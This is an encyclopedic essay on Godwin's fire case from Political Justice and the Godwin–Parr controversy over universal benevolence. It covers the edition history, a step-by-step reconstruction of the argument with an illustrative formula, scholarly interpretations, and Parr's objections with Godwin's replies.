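# Godwin's fire case and the Godwin–Parr controversy over impartial rescue

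## Godwin, Parr and the quarrel over universal benevolence

The English philosopher William Godwin published the fire case, a thought experiment, in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* in 1793. A palace is on fire, and a rescuer can save only one of two people, Archbishop Fénelon or one of his servants. Godwin argued that the rescuer should save Fénelon because his life would do more good for more people, even if the servant was the rescuer's mother.

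In April 1800 Samuel Parr, a clergyman and until then a friend of Godwin's, preached a sermon in London against the moral doctrine behind the case. In *Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), Godwin gave up part of what he had written about love of family but kept his standard of right action. Philosophers still argue over whether a person may put parents, children and friends ahead of a stranger when saving the stranger would do more good.

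In Godwin's fire case, the choice is between saving Fénelon and saving his chambermaid. Godwin settles it before he brings in kinship, and only then supposes that the chambermaid is also a relative and asks whether this changes anything. People often remember the case, not quite accurately, as a choice between Fénelon and one's mother. *William Godwin* (2020), a chapter in *Mary Wollstonecraft in Context*, correctly gives the choice as Fénelon or his chambermaid, even if the chambermaid is one's wife or mother. In the later editions Godwin replaced the chambermaid with a valet, and the wife or mother with a brother or father. He reprinted this male version in his 1801 pamphlet answering Parr, so the mother does not appear there.

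### Godwin, Fénelon and Parr

Godwin (1756–1836) was the seventh of thirteen children of a Dissenting minister (a Protestant clergyman outside the Church of England). He also trained as a minister and held a post at Stowmarket in Suffolk, where he read the French philosophers d'Holbach, Helvétius and Rousseau, lost most of his religion and fell out with his congregation. In 1782 he moved to London to live by writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes how, in the summer of 1791, he persuaded the publisher George Robinson to support him while he wrote a survey of recent political philosophy. The survey grew into *Political Justice*, the founding work of philosophical anarchism. Godwin held that government corrupts people and keeps them dependent, and that they will need it less as knowledge spreads.

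The book made him famous, and his novel *Caleb Williams* (1794) added to his fame. In March 1797 he married Mary Wollstonecraft, the author of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. She died that September after giving birth to their daughter, the future Mary Shelley.

François Fénelon (1651–1715) was archbishop of Cambrai in northern France and tutor to a grandson of Louis XIV. His *Telemachus* (1699), a thinly veiled attack on the French monarchy, follows the son of Ulysses on his travels as he learns how a king should rule. Godwin sets his fire at the moment when Fénelon conceives the book, so everything its readers will gain from it depends on Fénelon's rescue.

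Samuel Parr (1747–1825) was a schoolmaster, a celebrated Latinist and the parish clergyman of Hatton in Warwickshire. He was a Whig who supported the parliamentary opposition to William Pitt's government, but Godwin had always found him an advocate of old establishments, though with a heart "much better than his logic". The two families knew each other well. Parr's daughters came to a dinner party that Godwin gave in 1796, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists one of them, Sarah, among the women who had caught Godwin's interest in the months before he and Wollstonecraft became lovers.

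Each Easter, clergymen preached a series of Spital sermons before the Lord Mayor and aldermen of London. The name comes from the medieval priory and hospital of St Mary Spital, where the preachers once spoke from an outdoor pulpit. By 1800 the sermons had moved to Christ Church in Newgate Street. They encouraged the city's wealthier citizens to support its hospitals. Parr's listeners had come to hear about their duty to people in need, so it was natural for him to ask how far that duty reaches.

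### Four terms

Universal benevolence is concern for the good of all people, including distant strangers. Writers of the 1790s also called it universal philanthropy; "philanthropy" then still meant love of mankind rather than giving money. Private affections, also called "domestic affections" or "particular affections", are people's love for their own family and friends.

Partiality means giving someone's interests extra weight because that person is *your* mother, friend or countryman, and impartiality means giving no such extra weight. The general good is the total benefit to everyone an action affects, including people it affects only at a distance, such as the future readers of *Telemachus*. Godwin usually called this standard "justice". Parr, by Godwin's account, preferred "utility", and Godwin thought they meant the same thing.

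Universal benevolence does not require impartiality, or the reverse, though the two are easily confused. A father who cares about every child in the world but feeds his own first is universally benevolent without being strictly impartial. Impartiality without benevolence is possible too, as in a magistrate who decides every case on its merits but feels nothing for anyone in the courtroom. Godwin did not always keep the two separate, and at one point he refers to his standard of right action, with some irony, as "this terrible doctrine of universal philanthropy".

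### Why benevolence was a political word

In the 1790s, a person's answer to this question was a fair guide to their opinion of the French Revolution, although today the question looks purely philosophical. Its connection to politics was older than the Revolution.

Rémy Duthille's *Richard Price on Patriotism and Universal Benevolence* (2012) describes how British moral philosophers had disagreed for decades about how far human concern can extend. David Hume denied that universal benevolence exists. Adam Smith allowed that good will has no boundary, but thought that the happiness of the universe was God's business and that human beings should look after themselves, their families, their friends and their country. During the American War the debate spread beyond philosophers. In 1776 Soame Jenyns, a supporter of the war, argued that patriotism directly opposes the benevolence that Christianity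 demands. A London debating society then debated whether a rigid patriot could be a good Christian. Its audience decided unanimously that he could, and also voted against the war. Several Dissenting ministers preached against the war in the name of universal benevolence, while preachers on the government's side tended to answer that Christians owe their own countrymen an exclusive preference. Duthille's evidence suggests that the quarrel of the 1790s did not originate in France.

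On 4 November 1789 the Dissenting minister Richard Price preached in London to the Revolution Society, a club that commemorated the English Revolution of 1688. Godwin attended, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*. The sermon is more moderate about family and country than its reputation suggests. In *A Discourse on the Love of Our Country*, Price defined a country as a community of people under the same laws, and said that loving it requires no belief in its superiority to other countries. In his view, care begins with oneself, then extends to family, benefactors and friends, and then to one's country. He thought this arrangement wise because a person equally drawn to everybody would live in confusion. But he also said that "a narrower interest ought always to give way to a more extensive interest," and he called universal benevolence a far nobler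 principle than any "partial affections".

Price also named Fénelon, alongside Montesquieu and Turgot, among the writers who had prepared the way for the revolutions that friends of mankind were now celebrating. English reformers saw Fénelon as one of their own, which may help to explain why Godwin, who was not fond of churches, chose an archbishop as his example of a life worth saving.

Edmund Burke, a Whig politician whom Godwin had admired, published his answer, *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, in November 1790. The book is mostly about constitutions, property and the French court, but in it Burke also replies to Price on benevolence. He held that public feeling begins when we "love the little platoon we belong to in society", and that this love is the first link in a series leading to love of country and of mankind.

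Burke and Price both thought that affection starts close by and spreads outward, but they disagreed about what to do when near and distant interests conflict. Price always put the larger interest first. On Burke's view this is dangerous, because someone who learns to override small attachments for the sake of mankind may destroy the only thing that ever made him care about mankind. Duthille notes that Burke also saw a practical threat, because Price had welcomed events in France as a triumph that would help to bring down despots elsewhere. After 1790 "universal benevolence" was a catchword for sympathy with the Revolution, and radicals and loyalists fought over its meaning.

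*Political Justice* came out of this argument, and Godwin called it the child of the French Revolution in his preface. He finished writing in January 1793, and within weeks Britain and France were at war. Pitt, the prime minister, thought that two such expensive volumes would never find a mass readership. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the government might otherwise have prosecuted Godwin and his publisher for sedition. In 1794 the government charged leading members of the reform societies, several of them Godwin's friends, with high treason. He wrote a pamphlet against the charge, and juries acquitted the three men who stood trial.

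### The turn against Godwin

By his own account, Godwin heard little except praise for about four years, until the middle of 1797. He found the timing of the change suspicious. English friends of the Revolution had kept their faith through the September massacres, the execution of the king and Robespierre's Terror, but lost it when France was doing nothing worse than before. He concluded that they had realized the old governments of Europe would survive and wanted to make their peace with them. He also allowed for weaknesses he thought more forgivable than self-interest, such as the dislike of standing alone in one's opinions.

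This is the account of an injured party, and there were other causes. The war had stirred up patriotic feeling against reformers of every kind. Godwin also greatly helped his enemies in 1798 by publishing a memoir of Wollstonecraft that told the public about her lovers and the daughter she had had outside marriage. Old acquaintances dropped him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stream of attacks in loyalist newspapers and parodies in novels, reviews and pamphlets.

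The attack that hurt Godwin most came from his friend James Mackintosh, a lawyer who had defended the French Revolution against Burke in 1791. In 1799 Mackintosh lectured on the law of nature and nations in the hall of Lincoln's Inn, three times a week, to about a hundred people. He poured contempt on the "new philosophy" without naming Godwin, but much of the audience took Godwin to be the target. Godwin had already written to him on 27 January to protest at the language of the printed introduction, which included the phrase "abominable and pestilential paradoxes". Godwin went to two or three lectures and then stayed away because he could not reply from the floor.

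The principal dates of the controversy are these:

- February 1793: Godwin publishes *Political Justice*, with the chambermaid in the fire.
- Late 1795: the second edition appears, with 1796 on its title page.
- Late 1797: the third edition appears, with 1798 on its title page.
- 1799: Mackintosh lectures at Lincoln's Inn.
- 15 April 1800: Parr preaches his Spital sermon, which he prints in 1801 with long notes.
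- 1801: Godwin publishes his reply.

Parr joined the attack on Godwin late. According to the Bodleian Library's catalogue, Godwin wrote to him about the sermon and Mackintosh's lectures on 24 April 1800, nine days after the sermon, but he waited for the printed text before replying in public. He complained that Parr, who had the ability to lead opinion, had joined a cry "after it had already become loud and numerous". Yet Godwin also had reason to be grateful, because Parr had put his name to a published argument that Godwin could answer, and had identified and quoted him in the notes. Mackintosh had spoken in generalities to a closed room, and most of the others had written squibs. Godwin respected Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) as a serious book, but thought it attacked his conclusions and not his principles. His pamphlet deals with Mackintosh and Malthus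 too, though it has Parr's sermon in its title.

### "The famous fire cause"

The case got its nickname from Godwin's friend, the essayist Charles Lamb, in a letter of 27 December 1800 to Thomas Manning, a mathematics teacher at Cambridge (printed in E. V. Lucas's edition, *The Works of Charles and Mary Lamb, Vol. 5*, electronic edition, 2003). Godwin's tragedy *Antonio*, for which Lamb wrote an epilogue, had failed on its first night two weeks earlier. Godwin was now reading travel books about Persia to find a plot for another play, and Lamb pretended to be appalled that a moral philosopher should desert his subject for the stage. He bade a mock farewell to "dreams of political justice" and to the lawsuits in which he had been "counsel for Archbishop Fenelon *versus* my own mother, in the famous fire cause".

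"Cause" here means a legal case. In the joke, Lamb is a barrister who appears for the archbishop against his own parent. The joke is also early evidence of the misreading, because it leaves out the servant and makes the mother the other party to the suit. Lamb was joking and presumably knew better, but his editor, Lucas, made a worse error in earnest. Lucas writes in a note that Godwin compared the worth of *three* people, Fénelon, a chambermaid and Godwin's mother, only one of whom could be saved. He adds that there was a real fire at Cambrai, but that Fénelon was not present.

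Lamb called the case "famous" to a correspondent in Cambridge, without further explanation, some months before Godwin published his defence of it. This suggests that the case was already well known.

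## The argument for saving Fénelon, step by step

The fire case takes up only a few paragraphs of "Of Justice", the second chapter of Book II of *Political Justice*. Most people who look it up today will read the version with the valet, which Godwin printed only after 1793.

### Which text

Pamela Clemit, in *Political Justice: A Description of the Holograph Manuscript*, gives the title and date of each edition.

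| Edition | Published | Title ends | The servant | The relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 February 1793 | "General Virtue and Happiness" | chambermaid | wife or mother |
| Second | 26 November 1795 (title page: 1796) | "Morals and Happiness" | valet | brother or father |
| Third | December 1797 (title page: 1798) | "Morals and Happiness" | valet | brother or father |

Other words changed too. In 1793 the wife or mother might be "a fool or a prostitute", while in the later text the brother or father might be "a fool or a profligate". In the first edition Godwin asks what magic the pronoun "my" has "to overturn the decisions of everlasting truth". By the third edition, "everlasting" has become "impartial". These changes do not alter the reasoning, and the political theorist Robert Lamb, in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* (2006), finds the same argument in all three editions.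 He also mentions that scholars have offered several explanations for the change of sex.

Many online copies are dated 1793 but contain the later text. One is the Anarchist Library's copy of the *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, which begins with a "Summary of Principles" that Godwin wrote for the third edition. The widely copied text at the Anarchy Archives has the valet because it comes from an 1842 reprint of the third edition. The Ethics of Suicide archive at the University of Utah also has the valet, in an extract it dates to 1793. The quickest way to check the edition is by its title, since only the first edition's title ends with "General Virtue and Happiness". The 1793 wording is in Mark Philp's 2013 Oxford World's Classics edition and in Liberty Fund's online scan of the original *Enquiry*.

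### The premises

Godwin writes in continuous prose and takes some of the steps in a different order, but his argument comes to this:

1. Justice requires each person to do everything in their power for the benefit of the whole.
2. How I ought to treat someone depends only on that person's qualities and on my capacity to help.
3. A being with higher faculties is capable of a more refined happiness, and so has more worth.
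4. Fénelon has higher faculties than his servant.
5. Fénelon's life will also benefit thousands of people through *Telemachus*, and these readers will go on to benefit others.
6. Therefore Fénelon's life is more valuable than the servant's. (From 3 and 4 together, and separately from 5.)
7. Therefore a rescuer who can save only one of them ought to save Fénelon. (From 1 and 6.)
8. Therefore the servant, given the choice, ought to die in Fénelon's place. (From 1, 2 and 6.)
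9. Being the rescuer's mother, father or brother does not change the servant's faculties, or the good that the servant will do for other people.
10. Therefore the rescuer ought to save Fénelon even if the servant is a close relative. (From 1, 2, 6 and 9.)

Premise 1 is the most demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it from the first edition: "If justice have any meaning", I should contribute "everything in my power to the benefit of the whole". Godwin argues for it only after presenting the fire case. He says that a man holds his property as a trust and may not spend a shilling of it on a whim. If my neighbour needs ten pounds that I can spare, and I know of no better use for the money, he has as complete a right to it as if he held my bond. It follows that nobody can do anyone a favour: "I can only do him right." Godwin does not want people to ruin themselves, though,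 since a person can usually do more good in twenty years than in one.

A much weaker premise than premise 1 is enough to show that a rescuer with no connection to either person should save Fénelon. Saving him demands no more of this rescuer than saving the servant would, so the rescuer need only believe that, when the sacrifice is equal, one should help where help does more good. Many people who would never accept premise 1 believe that. But the servant's duty to die does need premise 1 at close to full strength, because the sacrifice is the servant's own life. Someone who thinks morality lets people refuse enormous sacrifices can accept the conclusion about the unrelated servant (7) without accepting the servant's duty to die (8). The same person can resist the conclusion about the mother (10), because letting one's mother burn is also an enormous sacrifice.

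Premise 2 is Godwin's impartiality, which he expresses in the biblical phrase "no respecter of persons". He uses it to correct another biblical maxim, that we should love our neighbour as ourselves. He thinks the maxim has merit as a popular principle but is not exact, because either I or my neighbour will probably be "a being of more worth and importance" than the other. So Godwin's impartiality means that a person's claim to rescue cannot depend on who is doing the rescuing, but it allows some people to have a stronger claim than others.

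Godwin supports premise 3 by comparing humans with animals. He argues that a man is worth more than a beast because his higher faculties make him capable of a better kind of happiness, and that "in the same manner" the archbishop is worth more than his valet. Later critics have attacked him for this step from a difference between species to a difference between two men. Premise 5 has a different weakness, because it requires the rescuer to know a good deal. Godwin can describe the readers of *Telemachus* because he is writing almost a century after its publication, but a rescuer at the fire could not have known about a book that Fénelon had only just thought of. Godwin also assumes without argument that the valet will do nothing comparable for other people.

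The order of Godwin's cases matters. He first says that if I were the servant, I should give up *my own* life for Fénelon's, and only then supposes that the servant is my mother or father. A reader who has accepted the first claim will find it awkward to insist on an exception for my relatives.

### Three arguments against the family tie

Godwin expects the most resistance to the conclusion about relatives, and he supports it with separate arguments about bad relatives, the word "my", and gratitude.

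The argument about bad relatives is the simplest. Godwin says that my brother or father may be a fool or a profligate, "malicious, lying or dishonest", and asks what it would then matter that he is mine. This works against anyone who thinks that a blood tie settles the question by itself, but it has much less force against someone who thinks that the tie adds something to a decent parent's claim. Nothing in the story suggests that the servant isn't decent. Robert Lamb points out that Godwin's conclusion also covers the affable, well-meaning parent. It must therefore rest on more than the possibility that one's father is a scoundrel.

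The argument rests on Godwin's claim that the word "my" has no bearing on the value of a life. He thinks that value is a fact about the life itself, and so cannot change according to who is speaking. "She is my mother" is what philosophers now call an agent-relative reason, one that refers back to the person who has it. It is a reason for her child and for nobody else in the crowd outside the palace. Godwin's test is to imagine how an impartial spectator "of an angelic nature" would judge the two people from above, and then to act on that judgment. Neither person is "mine" to such a spectator. Most of Godwin's later critics have pressed him on whether it follows that the word should carry no weight for the person making the choice.

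Godwin also considers the objection from gratitude, that he owes his father his existence and his support in infancy. He replies that when his father took on these cares, he was probably not moved by any particular benevolence towards a child who did not yet exist. But Godwin agrees that a voluntary benefit entitles the giver to some kindness in return, because it is evidence of a benevolent intention, which is a kind of virtue. This virtue would have been just as great if the benefit had gone to somebody else. Godwin concludes that I should esteem my benefactor for helping a human being, and that I have no additional reason to esteem him because he helped me.

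He then offers something close to a proof. If I prefer my benefactor to yours, and you prefer yours to mine, Godwin says that one of us must be wrong, because no man can be "both better and worse" than the same neighbour. This is valid if preferring someone means judging that person to be better. If it only means helping that person first, we no more contradict each other than two parents who each collect their own child from school. Godwin needs the first meaning but does not argue for it.

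From this Godwin concludes that gratitude "is no part either of justice or virtue". People often quote the phrase without explaining that he means gratitude in the sense of preferring someone *because* I was the one he helped. In the third edition he adds that his principles leave a real tie to one's benefactor, and even multiply such ties, since I ought also to be grateful for benefits to other people. He also expects that I will often prefer my own benefactor for the good reason that I have better evidence of his worth than of anyone else's.

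That last point is close to an objection Godwin had already tried to answer. The objection is that I cannot measure everyone's worth, so I am bound to think best of the people whose virtues I have seen for myself. Godwin accepts that this will happen but calls it an excuse for a mistake, which "can never change error into truth". He says we must distinguish the disposition behind a choice from the choice itself. A disposition to prefer virtue deserves approval even when it leads someone to choose the wrong man, but the choice is still wrong. Godwin would give this distinction much more weight in 1801.

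Godwin also considers the objection that an exchange of benefits among people who know each other increases the total amount of kindness, and so serves the general good. This is a utilitarian defence of partiality, but he first responds with indignation rather than by weighing the consequences. He asks whether it can promote the general good to treat a man who has one degree of worth as though he had ten. He then proposes a rival policy, in which each of us carefully inquires into the deserts of everyone we deal with and treats them accordingly. He is sure that its benefits would be beyond description, but offers no evidence. The reply is weak, because a world in which everyone is constantly assessing everyone else might easily contain less kindness than ours.

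Godwin finds "more truth" in one argument for favouring family, which holds that I should provide for my wife, children and relations before strangers. The argument is that society distributes support so irregularly that people who need care must be divided among those who can give it, and families are the division we have. But Godwin limits this to "ordinary cases". He thinks the argument has no power against more urgent cases, which will continually arise and presumably include the palace fire.

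### The rule as a formula

Godwin never writes an equation, though he does call morality "a topic of calculation", in the passage on suicide at the end of the chapter. His rule for the fire is easy to put into symbols. Let *H* be the happiness that a person will enjoy if rescued, and let *E* be the effect of that person's survival on the happiness of everybody else. The value of saving the person is then

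*V* = *H* + *E*

and the rescuer should save whoever has the higher *V*. Kinship does not appear as a separate term. A mother's death would grieve her child, of course, but this grief is already part of *E*, where it counts exactly as much as the same amount of grief in a stranger.

These numbers are invented. Suppose Fénelon has 50 units of happiness ahead of him and the servant has 40, the difference being Godwin's "more refined" enjoyment. Suppose also that *Telemachus* will have 2,000 readers, each of whom gains half a unit from it and passes on a tenth of a unit to other people. This makes 1,000 units for the readers and 200 for those around them. I ignore everything else Fénelon might do. The servant's survival is worth 50 units to family and friends, including the rescuer.

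| | Own happiness (*H*) | Effects on others (*E*) | Value of rescue (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fénelon | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Servant | 40 | 50 | 90 |

Now let the servant be the rescuer's mother, and let the rescuer give her happiness extra weight by multiplying it by some number *k*. The value of saving her becomes 40*k* + 50. On Godwin's view *k* is always 1. If *k* is 10, like the man of one degree of worth whom we treat as if he had ten, her total rises to 450, and the rescuer should still save Fénelon. The verdict flips when

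40*k* + 50 = 1,250

which gives *k* = 30. A rescuer who counts a mother's happiness more than thirty times as heavily as a stranger's should save the mother. Most people do not think of their love for their parents as a number, but this shows where the disagreement lies. Someone can reject Godwin's view that *k* must be 1 and still agree with him about Fénelon, if the book does enough good. And someone who would save the mother however many readers the book might have is not using a multiplier at all, or else is using an infinite one.

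The choice also depends on how likely the rescuer thinks the book is to succeed. If *p* is the probability that Fénelon survives to write it and finds his readers, the value of saving him falls to 50 + 1,200*p*. The two lives are then equal in value at a *p* of 1 in 30 for an impartial rescuer, and 1 in 3 for a rescuer who multiplies a mother's happiness by ten. So a fairly modest partiality, combined with ordinary doubts about an unwritten book, is enough to lead a rescuer to save the mother.

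Without *Telemachus*, the totals are 50 for Fénelon and 90 for the servant, so the formula favours the servant, whether or not she is the rescuer's mother. This is partly because the example leaves out the rest of the archbishop's work. But it also shows that Godwin's two reasons for preferring Fénelon, his superior faculties and the good he will do for others, can favour different people. A servant may have a less refined mind but more people who depend on her. Godwin chose a case in which both reasons favour Fénelon, so he never had to say which matters more.

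### Is the argument utilitarian?

Modern ethicists usually use Godwin's name as shorthand for act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest total good. The formula *V* = *H* + *E* fits that theory. But people have argued for utilitarianism in two ways, and scholars disagree about which one Godwin used. The first starts from a basic duty to treat people as equals, which we fulfill by giving the same interests the same weight and adding them up. The second starts from a basic duty to bring about as much good as possible, and holds that people matter because good occurs in their lives.

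The philosopher Marcia Baron puts Godwin on the second route. Robert Lamb reports that she thinks Godwin's view rests on a duty to promote the general good and owes little to any idea of fairness or equality. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, thinks that Godwin starts from the equal consideration of interests, which leads to the same rescue. Barry's reading is natural enough given the formula, in which everybody's happiness has a multiplier of 1. The servant loses because *Telemachus* has so many readers, and the happiness of each counts as much as the servant's.

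Lamb goes further and argues that only half of Godwin's case is utilitarian. His evidence is a phrase that most commentators pass over. After ranking the archbishop above the valet for his higher faculties, Godwin introduces the benefits of *Telemachus* as "another ground of preference", in addition to the "private consideration" of Fénelon's distance from a mere animal. Lamb says it would make no sense to separate the two if the ranking by faculties were also about consequences. He finds a different meaning for it in the chapter on equality, where Godwin defends treating people according to "their merits and their virtues" and says that this is what we call equity. On this reading, the rescuer saves Fénelon partly as a reward he deserves.

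More simply, "private" may just mean considering Fénelon by himself, apart from his connections with others. Godwin says in the next sentence that we are connected not with one or two beings but with a society, a nation and in some sense the whole of mankind. His two grounds would then be the two terms of the formula, the happiness that Fénelon will enjoy and the happiness that he will give to others. These are different enough to list separately, and both are utilitarian. Godwin's definition of worth supports this reading, since it concerns the happiness that a being is *capable of*, not what it has done. At the time of the fire, Fénelon has not yet written *Telemachus*, so the rescuer cannot be rewarding him for it.

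Lamb has better evidence in the passage on gratitude, where Godwin does look back at what people have done and says that the disposition of the mind entitles a person to respect. He concludes that my neighbour's "moral worth, and his importance to the general weal" are the only standard for how I should treat him. Lamb reasonably asks whether the "and" joins two standards or describes one. But the idea of reward fits badly with the rest of the book. On punishment, Godwin argues that an assassin can no more help the murder than the dagger can, and that "there is no such thing as desert". Lamb replies that the fire is an extreme emergency, in which Godwin can appeal to a principle that he rejects for punishment and property. This is hard to accept, because even an emergency cannot make people deserving if nobody ever deserves anything. Lamb leaves open which of the two grounds is fundamental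 for Godwin.

Mark Philp doubts the utilitarian label for a different reason. He argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Godwin is closer to perfectionism, the view that the good life consists in developing human capacities to the full and not simply in pleasure. On Philp's reading, Godwin holds that the growth of human understanding both promotes the general good and is the general good. Philp infers that the theory cannot be consequentialist, because a consequentialist must be able to separate the end from the means. He also stresses that Godwin finds virtue in an agent's intention and insists that people should act on their own private judgment, neither of which is simply a matter of results.

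The inference about means and ends seems too quick. One person's understanding can be a means to another's, and this is how *Telemachus* is supposed to work, with each reader who sheds an error going on to improve other people. So a perfectionist can add up gains in wisdom as a utilitarian adds up gains in happiness, and only the unit changes in the calculation about the fire. Philp is more persuasive about what Godwin valued than about the structure of his theory, though the chapter can be read either way even on what he valued. Godwin credits *Telemachus* with curing its readers of "error, vice and consequent unhappiness". Unhappiness comes last in that list, but it may be the reason for caring about the other two.

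The answer also depends on the edition. Lamb notes that Philp himself accepts the utilitarian label from the second edition onwards. By the third, Godwin declared in the "Summary of Principles" that pleasure or happiness is the true object of moral inquiry, and that justice aims at "the greatest sum" of it. Around 1800 he listed the neglect of pleasure and pain among the first edition's three main errors, and said he had since corrected it. Godwin was therefore a utilitarian by his own description in the editions with the valet, but his position in the first edition, which has the chambermaid, is harder to classify.

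Barry and Lamb also disagree about how often Godwin's rule should override a family tie. Barry thinks the original argument would oblige me to sacrifice my parent for even a slight gain in total future good. Lamb replies that Godwin regarded Fénelon's death as a disaster on a grand scale and let people put their families first in ordinary cases. Lamb compares the fire to an example of Barry's, in which terrorists will kill a man's family unless he plants a bomb that is certain to kill thousands. Barry agrees that the man must refuse, so Lamb thinks the two of them differ only about how much *Telemachus* was worth.

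But the chapter better supports Barry on this point. Godwin allows for family provision only because society is badly organised, and he tells us to admit even that argument "with great caution". His rule counts any gain to strangers, however small. With the invented numbers, the servant's total is 90, and if Fénelon's were 91, the rescuer would still have to save him instead of his own mother.

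## Parr's case against universal benevolence and Godwin's direct answers

Parr's sermon is mainly about how belief in universal benevolence affects people, and he did not dispute Godwin's calculations. He thought the belief made people worse sons, friends and citizens without benefiting the human race.

Parr was in a slightly awkward position, because he had to urge his listeners to help strangers while attacking philosophers who urged much the same thing. He was recommending London's five royal hospitals, which included Bethlehem for the insane and Christ's Hospital for poor children, and the people in them were strangers to almost everyone in the church. In the first part of the sermon he asked how far love for particular people is compatible with benevolence to everyone, and in the second he defended charitable institutions against the French statesman Turgot.

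The printed sermon and its notes fill 161 quarto pages. The Edinburgh Review quoted the sermon's main passages in its first issue, in October 1802, after comparing the book to Parr's wig, which it described as rather large in front and boundless behind. The review was unsigned, but Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical, an index to magazines of the time, attributes it to Sydney Smith, a clergyman and wit who had helped to found the journal.

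Before Parr preached, Godwin had used the preface to his novel *St. Leon* (December 1799) to take back part of what he had written about family affection, and had sent Parr a copy of the novel. In a letter of 29 April 1800, printed in C. Kegan Paul's *William Godwin* (1876), Parr says that the preface was the only part he had read. He also quoted the preface in the notes to his sermon, so he can hardly have missed the retraction. In the same letter he ended the friendship, asking Godwin not to write or visit again.

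### Ties that do not recover

Parr describes the damage to private affections in two stages. First, when people struggle to "grasp the collective interests of the species", their kindred, friends and countrymen "drop from the mind", and the association that attached them to these people dissolves. The loss is then supposed to become permanent, because the philanthropist now believes that these few people matter little compared with mankind, and this belief keeps the old feelings from returning at full strength. Parr claims only that family and friends lose the "strong and lasting hold" they once had on such a person, not that they lose all hold.

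He thought other virtues could go wrong in the same way. Some men admire courage so much that they rush into romantic adventures, and others are so eager to spread the true religion that they defeat their own purpose. In each case a good quality grows until it displaces everything else a person ought to care about.

This objection is stronger than it may look because it applies even if there is never a fire. A son who reads *Political Justice* might agree that he should leave his mother in the burning palace, and never face that choice. He would still have ranked her below an archbishop, and Parr worries that he would treat her accordingly when she is merely ill or lonely, or wants a letter from him.

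Godwin replied that the affections are much tougher than this. Nearly everything people do, he argued, comes from feeling rather than from the understanding, and the love of parents, children and friends is "twisted with our very natures", so a moralist has no great need to recommend it. Godwin thought that too much of this love was far more common than too little. He described an ignorant parent who would let millions perish to spare a favourite child a moment's displeasure, and patriots who celebrate the slaughter of their neighbours and throw stones at a foreigner in the street. Someone who works himself up into a love of all mankind is unlikely to stay that way, since daily life will soon "pull him down from his enthusiastic eminence". Godwin expected that we would often stop acting on the principle of universal benevolence, and would then be governed again by the same feelings as everyone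 else.

The two men therefore disagree about a matter of fact. Parr thinks the feelings don't fully recover, and Godwin thinks they recover more or less by themselves. Neither offers much evidence. Godwin's examples of the bad parent and bad patriots show that affection can be excessive in people who have never thought about universal benevolence, but Parr's claim was about people who have thought about it a great deal.

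Parr believed that he had seen Godwin's opinions do harm. In the letter that Kegan Paul prints, he writes to Godwin of their "dreadful effects" on the conduct, peace and welfare of "two or three young men" whom he had loved. He does not name them or describe what happened. In his notes on the letter, Godwin called the sentence "mysterious and terrible" and said that presumably only Parr could explain it. Without the details, nobody can tell whether the cause was *Political Justice* or something else that happened to young radicals in the 1790s.

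A letter Godwin wrote home from Ireland a few months after the sermon offers slight evidence on the other side. Writing about his daughter Mary, who was not yet three, and Fanny, Wollstonecraft's elder daughter, he said he had met other very nice little girls but "none that I love half so well or think half so good." England's best-known advocate of impartiality was plainly partial to the girls, and had even let this affect his judgment of merit. But by 1800 he had changed his mind about family affection, so the letter can't clearly show how his earlier doctrine affected people who believed it.

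Even if Parr was right, it would not follow that the rescuer should save the mother, because a belief can be true and still be bad for the people who hold it. But Godwin would have to give up his advice to keep the general good constantly in mind. If that habit does lasting harm to families and brings no larger benefit, it is wrong by Godwin's own standard.

### The "cloke"

Parr thought the worst feature of universal benevolence was that people could use it as a "cloke" for feeling nothing where others feel and doing nothing where others act. He compared its advocates to the Stoics, the ancient philosophers who taught mastery of the passions. He had heard it said that the Stoics were better at weakening tender feelings than at producing courage. He thought modern reformers might likewise find it easier to give their disciples an excuse for neglecting ordinary duties than to get them to perform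 extraordinary ones.

Godwin agreed that a bad man could hide behind philanthropy, as he could behind the best principles of morality or the most admired religious institutions. But he thought this unlikely, because philanthropy was not popular enough, "at least in our days", to compete with pretended piety and patriotism, which knaves had always used to deceive fools. He also argued that nothing could be more hostile to real philanthropy than negligence, because the doctrine requires people to devote their talents, strength and time to the general good. He compared philanthropy to a bank in which every living creature has an interest. Those nearest to us have the first claim, because we have the most opportunities to benefit them.

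Godwin's point about popularity is funny but a weak defence. By his own account, his book had met with almost nothing but praise for four years, so until recently a hypocrite could have gained something by professing its principles. His reply about negligence is sound but limited, because a philanthropist who neglects his children fails by the standard of philanthropy as well as by Parr's.

Parr was thinking of sincere people as well as hypocrites. He says that universal benevolence tempts people to substitute "the ease of speculation" for "the toil of practice", and that it deludes them about their own virtue. Such a person mistakes his warm thoughts about distant nations and future ages for achievement. His neighbours can see whether he feeds his children, but it is much harder for anyone, including the man himself, to see whether he is doing any good to people who have not been born. Parr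 hints at this when he says that ordinary people act with "visible and useful, though limited effect". Godwin explains in his answer what a consistent philanthropist would do, but not how a person might find out that he isn't one.

People can also use family affection as an excuse for neglecting their duties. A rich man who wanted to give nothing to the hospitals could say that he had daughters to provide for. For this objection to count against Godwin, Parr would have to show that people neglect more of their duties when they care about mankind than when they care mainly about their own relations, and he does not try to show this.

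### Unusual duties

In his sermon, Parr complained that philanthropists neglect the usual duties of life in pursuit of others that are "unusual, and indeed imaginary". He was criticising a whole way of living, in which a succession of "airy projects", eager hopes and violent efforts ends in disappointment that every wise man could have predicted. This description would have reminded anyone listening in 1800 of France.

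Godwin took these words as a description of the fire case, which made them easier to answer. He agreed that the case was unusual, and supposed it might hardly happen once in an age. But he denied that it was imaginary, and gave two examples from ancient history. Timoleon of Corinth took part in killing his own brother, who had made himself a tyrant. Lucius Junius Brutus, a founder of the Roman republic, put his sons to death for conspiring to bring back the kings. Godwin said both men decided "precisely on the same principles" as a rescuer who chooses Fénelon.

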